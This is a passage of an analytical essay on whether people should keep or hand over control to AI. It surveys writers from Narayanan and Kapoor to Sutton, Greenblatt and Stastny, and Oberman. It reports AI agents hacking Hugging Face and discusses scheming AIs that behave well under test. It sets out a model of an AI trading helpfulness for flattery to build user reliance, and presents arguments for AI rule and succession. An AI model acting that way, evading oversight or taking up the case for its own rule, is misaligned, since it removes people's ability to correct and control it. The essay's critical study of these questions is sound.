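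Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is driverless cars. Waymo was the most careful of the big developers and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its driverless car unit. They think safety helped cause success. But Waymo's reward for being careful is that passengers let its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. The same market that punished companies for unreliable AI rewarded handing control to reliable AI. If AI keeps getting more reliable, this natural check on handing over control will get weaker.

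They admit that markets and regulators did much worse with social media, where it is hard to show that a product caused a particular harm. A gradual loss of control would probably be hard to trace to a particular product too.

It is also unclear how much would be left to supervise. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of the decisions that someone like Apple's Tim Cook makes. When machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to brain power, but the post raises the question of what they would turn to once machines replaced that too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would turn to oversight and specification. That works only if the supervisors can still tell good work from bad and the AI cannot talk them out of their objections. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully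 better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but if they are wrong, supervisors might lose control even while they keep their jobs.

Slow change is also less reassuring about a handover than about a sudden seizure of power. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that AI could have gradual effects and still be unlike earlier technologies. Gradual disempowerment could also take decades. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan still expects AI's main effects to take decades, and says that people have a lot of collective agency over how it changes their professions and democracy. People would have time to use that agency, but they might not. The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, where a slow human decision could do the most harm.

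Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their view. In May 2026, in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they noted that slow adoption does not protect against attackers, who can do harm with AI without first reorganising a company around it. They qualified it further after the agent incidents, in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and say that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they do not consider the control of AI agents a solved problem. They say that controlling more capable agents will take new research, usable tools and changes in how AI companies operate, and they want those companies to be liable for what their agents do.

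In 2025 they argued that people could stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They are now "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI, given the right investments and policies. This is more plausible than their earlier view, but it makes human control depend on companies and governments choosing to pay for it.

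## The view that people should hand over control deliberately

Some people think keeping control would do more harm than good. A few of them believe AI would govern better than people do. Others would prefer to keep people in charge, but expect that refusing to hand over control will at some point be more dangerous than handing it over.

### Better decisions than people make

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes a detailed case for letting AI govern. Its author, a utilitarian blogger writing under a pseudonym, wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He argues that AI should make most high-stakes decisions, and that the AI making them should think hard about moral questions and change its values when it finds good reasons to. He points out that someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

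He expects AI to surpass people in virtue, competence and speed. Developers can aim for compassion and honesty from the start, whereas evolution shaped people without regard for morality. He thinks today's AI models are already kinder and more reflective than people. If Anthropic's model Claude were coherent enough to be president, he suspects he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. A superintelligent AI could also solve problems that people could not, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them on competition. If technology advances very quickly, some threats may develop too fast for any person to respond.

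The claim about virtue is the weakest of these. A chatbot may give sensible answers about a decision but behave differently when it has power and is under pressure. For example, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong.

Much of the argument depends on how much people could lose through moral mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog imagines three kinds of future: an optimal world, where the correct values determine what happens; a compromise world, where a fair bargain among reasonable moral views does; and an unguided world, where no moral view does, much as today. He guesses that a compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world would have less than a tenth of the value of a compromise world, and so less than 1% of the value of an optimal one. He expects an unguided world if people stay in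 charge.

The gaps are so large because plausible moral theories differ enormously on what to do with great resources. Totalism values a population by adding up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories hold that an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose the same resources could support either 1 million people with a welfare of 1 each, or 1,000 people with a welfare of 20 each. Under totalism, the larger population is worth 1,000,000 and the smaller one 20,000, a ratio of 50 to 1. Under a critical-level theory with a threshold of 5, each life in the larger population counts as −4, so that population is worth −4 million, while the smaller one is worth 15,000. A civilisation that followed the wrong theory could waste nearly everything or do terrible harm, and philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

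If there are no moral facts to find, Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI should act like a parliament of the views people would reach after ideal reflection. If half of people would become totalists, totalism would get half the seats.

His percentages are guesses, and they depend on how much one cares about distant places and possible beings. Someone who thinks a good future is mainly one where people on Earth live well would see a much smaller gap between the three worlds and have much less reason to hand over control.

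### Why not just take the AI's advice?

Bentham's Bulldog thinks people should stay in charge and consult a wise AI for a time, but doubts that this would be enough in the long run. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and he thinks most people would ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. The moral errors that remain also tend to be the ones people least want to correct, since they have already made the changes they didn't mind making.

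If he is right, the AI would be most valuable when it did things that people oppose. But anyone who would reject its advice because they oppose what it recommends has the same reason not to put it in charge. He replies that people already accept something similar when they leave the world to future generations whose values they may not share.

He also argues against giving people a veto, because a chess beginner who could veto Magnus Carlsen's moves would only make Carlsen play worse. The comparison works because the beginner and Carlsen both want to win. A patient knows less than the surgeon, but refusing an operation can still protect something that matters to the patient and not to the surgeon. A veto over an AI's decisions would sometimes make them worse, but it would also give people some protection if the AI's aims differed from theirs.

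### Six conditions for a handover

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over most critical decisions to any current AI. He wants AI to meet six conditions first:

- **Alignment:** strong evidence that it has no hidden plans against people, either from consistently good behaviour when it could misbehave or from research that reveals its motives.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** a real interest in finding moral truths, and a willingness to hold views that people don't hold.
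- **No lock-in:** a willingness to keep revising its values rather than making its current ones permanent.
- **Coherence:** preferences that stay fairly stable and change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence:** enough ability for the decisions it will make, and immense superiority to people before it makes most of them.
- **Testing:** a record of good decisions when less is at stake, such as in running a company, followed by a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

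An AI's philosophical aptitude would be very hard to check. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. They could judge whether its arguments were careful and original, but he also expects the right moral view to look bizarre, so they might give the same rating to an AI that had discovered a strange truth and one that had argued itself into a strange mistake. Openness to change also makes alignment harder to test, because the AI would be tested before the handover and free to change its values afterwards.

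The builder of an AI that met all six conditions might still want to use it to gain power. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project to build the AI, or a rule that the leading companies' models must all agree on a plan before governments follow it. Requiring agreement would give some protection against a company that had secretly trained its model to favour the company, but less against a shared mistake, since the models learn from much of the same text.

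### What people would get in return

Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry that a handover would disenfranchise humanity. He expects nearly all future beings to be digital minds (conscious minds that run on computers), which would have no say if only humans had power. He proposes a compromise in which people keep the solar system and AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe. He also thinks democracy may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. Few people object that children can't vote, and nobody thinks the public must have a say in which cancer treatments to develop. Even if losing the vote is a real harm, he argues, AI rule might help billions of digital beings for every human who lost it.

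Nobody knows whether digital minds would be conscious. If they were, justice might well require giving them a say, but this could leave people with hardly any. If 8 billion people and 800 billion digital minds had one vote each, people would have about 1% of the votes. People under AI rule would also be worse off than children, who get the vote when they grow up.

The offer of the solar system is more attractive, because most people care far more about Earth than about distant galaxies, and they might knowingly accept it. But the AI would control vastly more resources than people would, so they would depend on it to keep the agreement.

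### Peaceful transfer and succession

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who co-founded the automation company Mechanize, thinks a transfer of power to AI could be acceptable even if AI is no wiser than people. He expects humans to lose most of their influence even under strict regulation, and argues that this won't necessarily be bad if it happens peacefully. In his view, AIs with goals of their own may deserve control over the future as much as human children do.

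Barnett compares people today to 18th-century aristocrats, who might have kept their power for a few more decades by blocking the Industrial Revolution. But many of them gained from it personally, some became industrialists, and over time they came to care more about other people's welfare than about their own class's dominance. He admits that few people now share his view of AI.

He also expects the law to protect people. War is wasteful and risky, so even AIs with very different goals from ours would usually do better by trading and compromising. The laws governing that trade would develop from ours, and people could keep their property and become much richer while losing most of their relative power.

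This gives AIs a good reason not to start a war, but not necessarily a reason to leave the law as it is. Suppose AIs came to own 95% of all capital but had no vote. Governments would be tempted to tax that capital away, and AIs would have a reason to resist. If AIs had votes in proportion to their numbers or wealth, they could change the property laws themselves. People might also fare worse than the aristocrats, whose children could become bankers or engineers and do as well as anyone else. A human child could not grow up to compete with a superintelligent AI. Barnett suggests people might upload their minds to computers and join the AIs, but nobody knows how to do this.

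Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on training AI through rewards, thinks that people should welcome their successors. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
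3. They will go beyond human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or humans augmented by it, will take over from people as they are now. The last step of his argument is essentially the second species argument, and it rests on the same single case. Even if the takeover is inevitable, it may not be good, and Sutton grants that the outcomes could be good or bad.

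Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming succession. He told Patel that the universe is moving from things that replicate, such as plants and people, to things that intelligent beings design and understand. He thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and take pride in them. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he opposes centralised control based on fear and recommends a sense of adventure instead. According to Import AI (2023), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Sutton expects that people could arrange a comfortable retirement for themselves.

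Sutton also thinks some AIs may deserve freedom. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in which Sutton suggested that people might treat some AIs more like citizens than tools, though not systems such as self-driving cars. He argued that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and compared living alongside free AIs to how people with different goals already live together. People can do this partly because none of them is much more powerful than all the others combined.

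Patel replied that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human too and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He added that someone in Russia in the 1900s who wanted change should have asked what kind before supporting a revolution. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the world, and that he is open to change because he thinks the current situation is pretty bad. But he agreed that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable. If no one can speak for humanity, no one can agree to succession on its behalf, and if succession is inevitable, refusing would make no difference.

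### Handing over because time runs out

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny of the AI safety organization Redwood Research described how people might hand over control in an emergency. They want people to keep control of long-run questions such as how to govern Earth, but they think people may have to rely on AI to survive long enough to answer them.

"Deferring" to AIs here means letting them do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, managing other dangers, and making strategic decisions. People could not stop these AIs if they turned out to be hostile. This would be both a decision handover and a trust handover, in the terms of Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs*.

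They expect AIs with the ability of top human experts to work perhaps more than 30 times faster than people. At that speed, an AI could do a year of an expert's work in about 12 days. A company whose staff reviewed every important decision would fall far behind one whose staff didn't. If the faster company or a hostile state had a dangerous AI, the careful company might be unable to protect anyone. Treating its own AI as a possible enemy would also stop working once the AI became capable enough to get around the precautions.

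Greenblatt and Stastny think that fully deferring to AIs is probably the best strategy available if developers are in a great rush and cannot gain more time, though they don't argue for this at length. They also say that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that more time for safety work would be much better. AI companies would be partly responsible for the rush and could reduce it by slowing down together.

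Greenblatt and Stastny would hand over control to AIs that can take over safety research and strategy but are only slightly more capable than that work requires. More capable AIs are more likely to be scheming (pretending to be loyal while pursuing other aims), are harder to oversee, and could do more damage if someone stole or misused them. Because the first AIs would work quickly, they could consider carefully whether to build and trust more capable ones without taking long by human standards.

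Extra speed would not be worth these risks, because people would still need time to prepare. Suppose people need three months to make a handover safe, and the AIs must then do work that would take people 20 months. AIs 20 times faster than people would finish that work in one month, so the whole process would take four months. AIs 500 times faster than people would finish it in just over a day, but the whole process would still take about three months, which is only about a quarter less.

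### What would show that an AI is trustworthy?

Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that a reasonable target is AIs that have the judgement of top human safety experts and behave at least as well as a group of fairly virtuous researchers. The AIs would have to stay that way through the equivalent of years or decades of work, and accept correction or shutdown by a group of people or a human-run institution.

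They propose several kinds of test. Developers could withhold what people know about a scientific field, let the AI work on it from an early stage, and compare its progress with what humans found. They could ask it to reproduce unpublished research, whose answers it could not have memorised, and test whether it cheats when cheating looks easy. They could also train similar AIs under weaker and stronger supervision. If weak supervision leads to much worse behaviour, the AIs may have learned to satisfy their supervisors rather than to do the work well, and even the best available supervision might not be enough.

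Greenblatt and Stastny would also run long trials. If a full handover were going to last five months, a one-month trial would be a fifth as long. In that month, an AI working at 50 times human speed would do over four years' worth of one person's work. But people might need years to tell whether its work on philosophical or strategic questions was any good.

These tests could reveal an AI with poor judgement, but probably not a scheming one, because a schemer would behave well whenever it suspected a test. Greenblatt and Stastny assume for most of their discussion that developers have dealt with scheming in some other way. That is a big assumption, since a scheming AI would make a handover disastrous. Developers also cannot safely rehearse the most dangerous tasks, such as building a more powerful AI.

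Greenblatt and Stastny hope that the first AIs, if they are good enough, will make their successors more trustworthy, and that those successors will do the same. They put the chance that the AIs would manage the risks at perhaps more than 90%, given a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers. Without a good start, the same process could make things worse with each generation.

The standard of evidence for handing over control would also depend on the alternatives. Greenblatt and Stastny would hand over control once doing so looked better than every alternative, and they note that the best option might be extremely risky by then. A company could follow their reasoning correctly and still put an AI it barely trusted in charge, because everything else looked worse. Its choice would be little evidence that it wanted to give up control.

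### Getting control back

The August 2026 essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that a handover might be temporary. It suggests that the AIs might slow technological progress, because its pace would frighten them if they shared human values. They may be better than people at negotiating a slowdown, and may trust one another more easily if they can inspect each other's code, although one reader objected that today's AIs can't interpret even their own.

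The essay gives four reasons why AIs might return decisions to people:

- They might conclude that the handover was a mistake by human standards, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it or because the danger was smaller than it seemed.
- They might have achieved their limited goals, such as defeating a rogue AI.
- They might be unable to go further without becoming more capable or facing unfamiliar situations, and not know how to stay trustworthy if they did.
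- They might realise that their values are wrong, or that bad values are spreading among them, and be honest enough to step down.

The essay therefore recommends keeping human decision-making institutions. If an AI offered to give back control of a country whose parliament had closed, no recognised body could accept it, and whoever had the most soldiers might be best placed to step in. In the meantime, AIs could also take questions about human values to working institutions. Some of the people in those institutions would need to keep making real decisions, or they could forget how to.

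The essay's four reasons describe an AI that is willing to give up power, which is the kind people would have least need to remove. None of them would force an unwilling AI to do so. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal process for taking back control, like a constitutional convention. This would give people a clear right to take back control, but to use it they would need an AI that obeyed the law or the means to remove one that didn't. They would have a better chance of removing it if they had never let it control the army, the electricity supply or the courts that would rule on its removal.

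### Would a kind master still be a master?

Sparrow, who objected to Minsky's hope that computers might keep people as pets, thinks that even a perfectly benevolent AI ruler would make people unfree. He relies on Pettit's republican theory of freedom, under which arbitrary power over someone is domination even if it is never used. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the other person's interests as that person sees them. A slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time.

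Governments constantly interfere in people's lives, for example through taxes and speed limits. Republicans think this is compatible with freedom if citizens can challenge the government's decisions, stop it when its reasons don't convince them and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow would say that an AI still dominated people if they could not stop it if it ever ignored them, even if it asked everyone's opinion before each decision and always took the answers seriously.

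Pettit's definition of domination doesn't depend on how the powerful party got its power. Someone who willingly signs a contract to become a slave is still a slave. By this standard, a fully informed and voluntary handover could leave people as dominated as a conquest would.

Sparrow also mentions Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow doubts that people could pass it with a superintelligent AI, even a friendly one, and thinks they would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how the AI might react.

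In answer to the suggestion that developers could guarantee the AI's friendliness, Sparrow argues that people would be unfree even if the AI never acted against their interests, as long as it could. They would be free only if it were unable to, perhaps because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. If someone could, the AI might be stuck with a fixed idea of what is good for people that later turned out to be wrong. His argument also applies to Greenblatt and Stastny's plan, since an AI that accepts shutdown only because it wants to might stop wanting to.

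Many ordinary arrangements would fail this standard if it were applied strictly. In most countries the army could seize power, and citizens rely largely on the soldiers not wanting to. But an army consists of many people who may refuse orders, and it needs pay, fuel and recruits from the society it would have to rule. Domination comes in degrees, and dividing power reduces it. Rivalry among several AIs would reduce it only if people could use that rivalry to protect themselves.

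Sparrow's argument identifies a real loss that kind treatment would not make up for, but it does not show how much people should give up to avoid that loss. If AI rule would prevent a war that killed a billion people, many would reasonably accept it. Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become AI's pets in some circumstances, though he calls the prospect a threat rather than a promise. His position is compatible with a handover in an emergency, but it is much harder to reconcile with Bentham's Bulldog's view that people should aim for a handover.

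### Is electing a representative the same thing?

Bentham's Bulldog describes representative democracy as a kind of handover, because voters let politicians make most decisions for them. This is partly right, since most voters know little about most laws, and one vote almost never decides an election.

But voters can remove their representatives. In July 2024, British voters ended 14 years of Conservative government, and Rishi Sunak resigned as prime minister the next day. If he had refused, civil servants, police officers and soldiers would have stopped taking his orders. A superintelligent AI might not need their help to stay in power, particularly if AI had already replaced them.

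Representatives also have roughly the same abilities as the people they represent. Voters don't need to understand a budget, because opposition politicians, journalists and economists can find its faults and are eager to point them out. No human critic could find the faults in the decisions of an AI far more intelligent than everyone else, so voters would have to rely on other AIs. And because politicians are people, they grow old, use hospitals and must live under their own laws after they leave office.

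People could try to make AI government more like democracy by having several AIs stand for election every five years. Voters could judge them by results such as prices and crime, as they often judge politicians now. This would be delegation in the full sense as long as the losing AI reliably gave up power and the AI in office could not manipulate the voters.

Bentham's Bulldog's favoured route, in which digital minds get political rights, has a further problem. Unlike people, digital minds could be copied before an election. In a country with 30 million human voters, a company that ran 40 million copies of one loyal model could win every election. Governments could limit the number of copies, but whoever set the limit would be choosing much of the electorate.

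He also compares AI to future generations, who take control of society without anyone deciding to hand it over. But parents raise their children for years, have roughly the same abilities as them, and keep their own vote until they die. With AI, people might lose their influence while still alive, and to something they could not outargue.

### Who could agree for everyone?

A company can hand its own affairs to AI if its owners agree, but it cannot consent for the rest of the world. In Greenblatt and Stastny's emergency, one developer might make the decision, and the AI might answer to a small group or to part of the United States government, although everyone else would depend on it too.

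A national vote would be a better basis for consent. It could bind those who voted against the handover, because they took part and could campaign to reverse it at the next election. That justification would be much weaker if no later election could reverse the handover. A vote in one country also wouldn't bind people in another. Humanity as a whole could consent only through a process in which most of the world took part, and no such process exists.

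Future generations would also inherit the handover. Every generation binds the next to some extent, for example through debts and constitutions, but later generations can repay the debts and amend the constitutions, though this may be hard. A generation can reasonably hand over control for itself, but its consent cannot justify making the handover permanent for everyone who comes later.

Bentham's Bulldog disputes that keeping control is the safer default. He notes that people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and he sees no obvious reason why human control that might later pass to AI is less risky than AI control that might later pass back. One reason human control is less risky is that people can still hand it over later, but they could get it back from a much more powerful AI only if the AI let them. His argument is stronger if the alternative to AI control is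 a human dictator who uses AI to stay in power, because the dictator's subjects might be no better able to get control back.

An emergency can justify acting without consent. Doctors operate on unconscious patients to save their lives, but they are supposed to do only what is necessary, and patients make their own decisions again once they wake up. Handing control to an AI to deal with an immediate danger might be defensible in the same way, if its task were narrow and people could take control back afterwards. Someone other than the AI should decide when the danger has passed, though human governments have sometimes kept emergency powers too long themselves. Egypt declared a state of emergency after President Sadat's assassination in 1981 and kept renewing it until 2012.

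## Whether people who keep the final say still decide

A person can keep the right to overrule an AI and never have a good reason to use that right. Narayanan and Kapoor think people could stay in control by supervising AI. Those who expect a gradual handover think the supervisors would end up approving whatever the AI proposed. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people should give up the veto, because using it would mostly make a wiser AI's decisions worse. Economists have studied a similar problem in companies, where bosses often know less than their subordinates.

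### Bosses who know less than their subordinates

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors but limited control over what the directors do.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects that look alike at first. Some would be disastrous, so neither would pick one blindly. Each can study the projects, and the more effort they put in, the more likely they are to learn every project's payoffs. The subordinate then proposes his favourite. If the superior has learned the payoffs, she chooses the project she likes best, whatever he proposed. If she hasn't, she accepts his proposal, because his favourite benefits her on average and her own guess could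 be disastrous. He then has real authority, although she could still overrule him.

Suppose the best project is worth 100 to her and his favourite is worth 80 to her on average. She has a 10% chance of learning the payoffs and he has a 90% chance. She really decides in 10% of cases and he decides in 81% (0.9 × 0.9). In the other 9%, neither knows enough, so they do nothing. She gets 74.8 on average, of which only 10 comes from her own choices. If she refused to approve anything she had not worked out for herself, she would get only 10.

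A better subordinate also gives her less reason to investigate. If he learns the payoffs 90% of the time, she can expect 72 from relying on him (0.9 × 80). Learning them herself would get her 100, a gain of 28. If he learned them only half the time, she could expect 40, and learning them herself would gain her 60.

Aghion and Tirole find that a superior is also more likely to approve proposals unchecked if she has many subordinates or if the decision is urgent. When several superiors share the profits, each may leave the checking to the others. A subordinate whose aims differ greatly from his superior's may withhold information that would help her investigate. An official supervising fifty AI agents that work faster than she can read would face several of these problems at once.

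In the model, companies have a reason to let subordinates decide, because people put more effort into finding good projects if their boss cannot overrule them. This reason may not apply to AI, which might work equally hard either way. If so, a company would lose little by keeping the formal right to overrule it. People might therefore keep formal control of AI for a very long time, even if they had little effective control.

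A veto can be useful even to a superior who knows very little. If one of the projects her subordinate might propose would be bad for her, she can refuse to approve any proposal until he proves it isn't that one. This works only if he can give her evidence she can check.

A veto can also affect decisions without being used. A subordinate may drop a project because he knows his superior would reject it, so a superior who never overrules anyone may still be getting what she wants. Counting vetoes is therefore a poor way to measure who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest also looking at whom the decisions benefit and whose favor people seek. If lobbyists began writing their briefings for a minister's AI instead of the minister, that would suggest the minister was losing control.

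### When it pays to overrule

In an invented example, an official and an AI each judge the same 100 claims for disability benefit, answering yes or no. The official is right 60% of the time and the AI 90%. Their errors are independent, so the AI is as likely to be wrong about a claim she gets right as about one she gets wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official right | 54 | 6 |
| Official wrong | 36 | 4 |

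They disagree about 42 claims, and the AI is right about 36 of those, or 86%. If she overruled it in 7 of the 42 cases, chosen at random, she would on average correct 1 mistake and make 6 new ones. As long as she can't tell which cases the AI has wrong, she will get the most claims right by never overruling it, but then every decision will be the same as it would have been without her.

She can improve on the AI's decisions if she knows something it doesn't. Suppose she has met the claimants, and this leads her to object strongly in 4 of the 6 cases where she is right and the AI is wrong. She also objects strongly in 3 of the 36 cases where the AI is right and she is wrong. If she overrules it in only those 7 cases, she corrects 4 mistakes and makes 3, so 91 of the 100 decisions are right instead of 90.

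This advantage disappears if the AI becomes good enough. Suppose it is right 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 claims, she would be right and the AI wrong about only 6, while the AI would be right and she wrong about 396. If she objected strongly in the same proportions as before, overruling the AI in those cases would correct 4 mistakes and make 33. She should then no longer overrule it, even though she knows the claimants as well as before.

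The AI's aims may also differ from the official's. Suppose its maker has a financial interest in 30 of the 100 claims. The AI is still right about 90% of the other 70, but by her standards it is right about only 10% of the 30. That makes 66 right decisions (63 + 3), more than the 60 she would get right alone. If she couldn't tell which claims its maker had an interest in, she would still do best to approve all the AI's recommendations, even though it would be working against her on those 30. If she could tell, and judged those 30 herself, 81 decisions would be right (63 + 18). Learning about the AI's aims could help her far more than meeting the claimants did.

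The example treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. An officer might refuse to launch a missile even if the AI recommending it is probably right, because a mistaken launch could be much worse than a mistaken delay. People therefore have a better case for keeping a veto over rare and irreversible actions than over routine ones.

### Trust that grows with the advice

An official who has the final say decides for herself how much to rely on an AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice, but whose advice affects how much people rely on it.

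The main variable is influence, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. If influence is 0.3, the person does what the AI recommends 30% of the time and otherwise does what they would have done without the advice. Some messages raise influence by building reliance, for example by flattering the person. A message with a strength of 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap between current influence and 1, so two of them raise influence from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.19. Influence can also fade when the AI stops building it.

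In each round, the AI is rewarded with the user's approval. It can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user rely more on the AI. The less helpful answer earns less approval now but more later, under the model's assumption that people who rely on an AI rate its answers more highly.

In Oberman's numerical example, the reliance-building answer earns the AI 0.1 units less approval in the current round. The first such answer raises its influence from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. These gains total about 0.097 in a 15-round relationship, which is less than the approval lost, and about 0.102 in a 16-round one. The AI therefore does best to build reliance only if the relationship lasts at least 16 rounds. If the relationship has no end date, Oberman's formulas imply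 that the AI would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47% of the time. An AI that gave more weight to future approval would continue for longer, and its influence could come close to 100%.

Checking an AI at release cannot guarantee that people will keep control. The AI could have almost no influence when developers test it in short conversations, then gain a great deal over months of use, even if its goals stay the same and each message looks harmless.

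Oberman measures people's power by what they could still guarantee if the AI gave the worst possible advice. By this measure, people lose power even to a kind adviser, much as Sparrow thinks people would be unfree under a kind master. The benefits official who approves everything gets 90 claims right but can't guarantee that any will be right.

In the model, an outside cap on the AI's influence would limit how much people could lose from then on, and wiping its memory often enough would remove its incentive to make people rely on it. Neither safeguard would undo what people had already done on the AI's advice, and both would make it less useful, since people often want an adviser who remembers them.

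The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the AI plans ahead to win approval and that it could recommend anything the person might do. It also assumes that reliance grows however bad the advice is, whereas real people tend to stop listening to advice that keeps turning out badly. People in the model either follow the advice or ignore it completely, but a real driver given an odd direction might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. But the model also leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skills they no longer practise, either of which could make the loss of control worse. Oberman cites research that found people deferring to chatbots, but he does not fit the model to any data, so it shows how people could lose control through advice, not how often they do.

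### Choosing an adviser one cannot judge

Ajeya Cotra imagines an eight-year-old heir who has to hire someone to run his company and knows very little about the candidates. In *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, a summary of a podcast interview with Cotra, he cannot see résumés or check references. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, the person he hires will also guide his life as a parent would, and decide such things as where he goes to school.

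Cotra meant this as a comparison with training AI, in which developers reward whatever looks good to them, but it also applies to people choosing an adviser. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants are loyal, and that 9 of the loyal ones and 72 of the other 90 pass a work trial. An applicant who passes then has a 1 in 9 chance of being loyal, barely better than the 1 in 10 chance the heir would get by choosing at random.

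His problem continues after he has chosen a manager. By 18, much of what he believes about business, and about what makes a good manager, may have come from that manager. He might sincerely want to keep a manager who has been robbing him for ten years. He would have the right to withdraw his consent, but hardly any knowledge of his own to help him decide whether he should.

Grace and Young use Henry VI as their example of a child monarch outmatched by his advisers. Henry did not choose his first advisers, and his council appointed a nobleman to supervise his education. He began to rule for himself in 1437, when he was nearly 16, but he still relied heavily on favourites, especially the Duke of Suffolk. Parliament impeached Suffolk in 1450, and Henry reluctantly banished him. Suffolk's opponents understood politics about as well as he did, but a far more capable AI adviser might have no equals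 except other AIs.

### How persuasive AI already is

The benefits official might try to settle a disagreement by discussing it with the AI. This would help only if the AI were less able to persuade her when it was wrong than when it was right.

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders across four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of 10 British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

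The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 ordinary people. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's views compared with the unrelated chat, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
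|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI shifted people's views by about 13 points. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as they did. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds.

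The AI seems to have been more persuasive mostly because it made more factual claims. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. An official who discussed her objections with the AI might therefore drop good objections about as readily as bad ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave about 21p more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but they had in mind something more serious than giving a few pence to charity.

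These results are weak evidence that AI could talk people into handing over power. A 13-point shift might turn a mild opponent of a policy into a mild supporter, but it would not change a committed opponent's view much. The participants had little at stake, and nobody in the conversation argued the other side. A proposal to put AI in charge of a country would presumably meet years of public opposition, including arguments written with AI.

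The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. But an adviser that people consult every day could renew its effect thousands of times, and the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. A temporary effect would also be enough if people agreed to something they could not reverse.

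An AI can persuade people without manipulating them. People who agreed to hand over control because an AI had given them accurate facts and good arguments might understand the decision better than they did before. But people who had heard false claims might feel just as well informed.

### Rival advisers and outside checks

Grace and Young suggest comparing rival AIs and their track records, as people already do with human experts. A patient who can't judge a surgeon's advice can ask another surgeon.

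A second opinion would help the benefits official. Suppose she consults two AIs that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree about 82 of the 100 claims and are right about 81 of those. She decides the other 18 herself and gets about 11 right, for a total of about 92, slightly more than the 90 she would get by following one AI. She also has real decisions to make again. But a third AI with the same record would get about 16 of those 18 right, for a total of about 97. Competition among AIs could therefore make the advice more reliable and still leave her with nothing to decide. Competition would help less if the AIs shared the same mistakes, because they would then agree when they were wrong.

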